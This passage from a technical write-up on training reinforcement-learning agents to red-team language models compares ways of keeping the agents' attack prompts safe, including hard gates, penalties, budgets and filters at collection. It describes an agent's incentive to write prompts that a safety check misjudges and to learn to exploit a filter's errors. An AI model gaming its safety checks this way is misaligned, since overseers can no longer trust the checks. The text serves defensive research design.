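The risks could also be greater for a red-teaming agent than for a defender. A defender can earn a high reward by refusing, and a judge can easily recognise a refusal as safe. A red-teaming agent has to write text that is judged safe but still makes the target fail, and the easiest way to do both may be to write a prompt that the check misjudges. Neither paper shows whether a probability or a budget would work when the agent has that incentive.

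### Choosing a design

If a fair share of the agent's prompts already pass the check and make the target fail, a hard gate is the best default. It has no weight to tune, never reinforces a rejected prompt, and saves calls to the target. Starting from a model trained on safe examples, as *ART* does, makes such prompts more likely.

If most prompts fail the check, the check's probability gives the agent more to learn from than a hard gate does. The team can switch to a hard gate once groups regularly contain successes. A weighted penalty is easier to add to an existing reward, but a small one may leave many prompts outside the allowed set. This may have happened with ADVPIE's penalty.

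A budget works best for faults that are acceptable in small amounts, such as gibberish, excessive length or repetition. It can also limit waste when a team plans to discard unsafe prompts. The team might accept 20% of its prompts being unsafe to keep the search productive, but not 80%. A budget is unsuitable for material that the team isn't allowed to possess at all, because it limits only the average and can still let some through.

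Many projects could combine a soft reward during the search with a hard filter when collecting prompts for the dataset. Suppose an agent trained with a soft reward writes unsafe prompts 20% of the time, but the success rate of its safe prompts has risen from 1% to 3%. If 60% of the unsafe prompts also succeed, 10,000 prompts yield 240 safe successes and 1,200 unsafe ones. A filter that misses 5% of unsafe prompts and rejects 3% of safe ones would keep 233 of the safe successes and 60 of the unsafe ones, so about a fifth of the dataset would still be unsafe.

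The filter at collection therefore has to be stricter than a check used only to guide the search. It runs on 1,440 successes instead of all 10,000 prompts, so the team can use a slower classifier or human review. If the filter misses 0.25% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly rejects 5.9% of the safe ones, about 226 safe successes and 3 unsafe ones remain. The team should also keep the filter's verdicts out of the reward, so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit the filter's errors.
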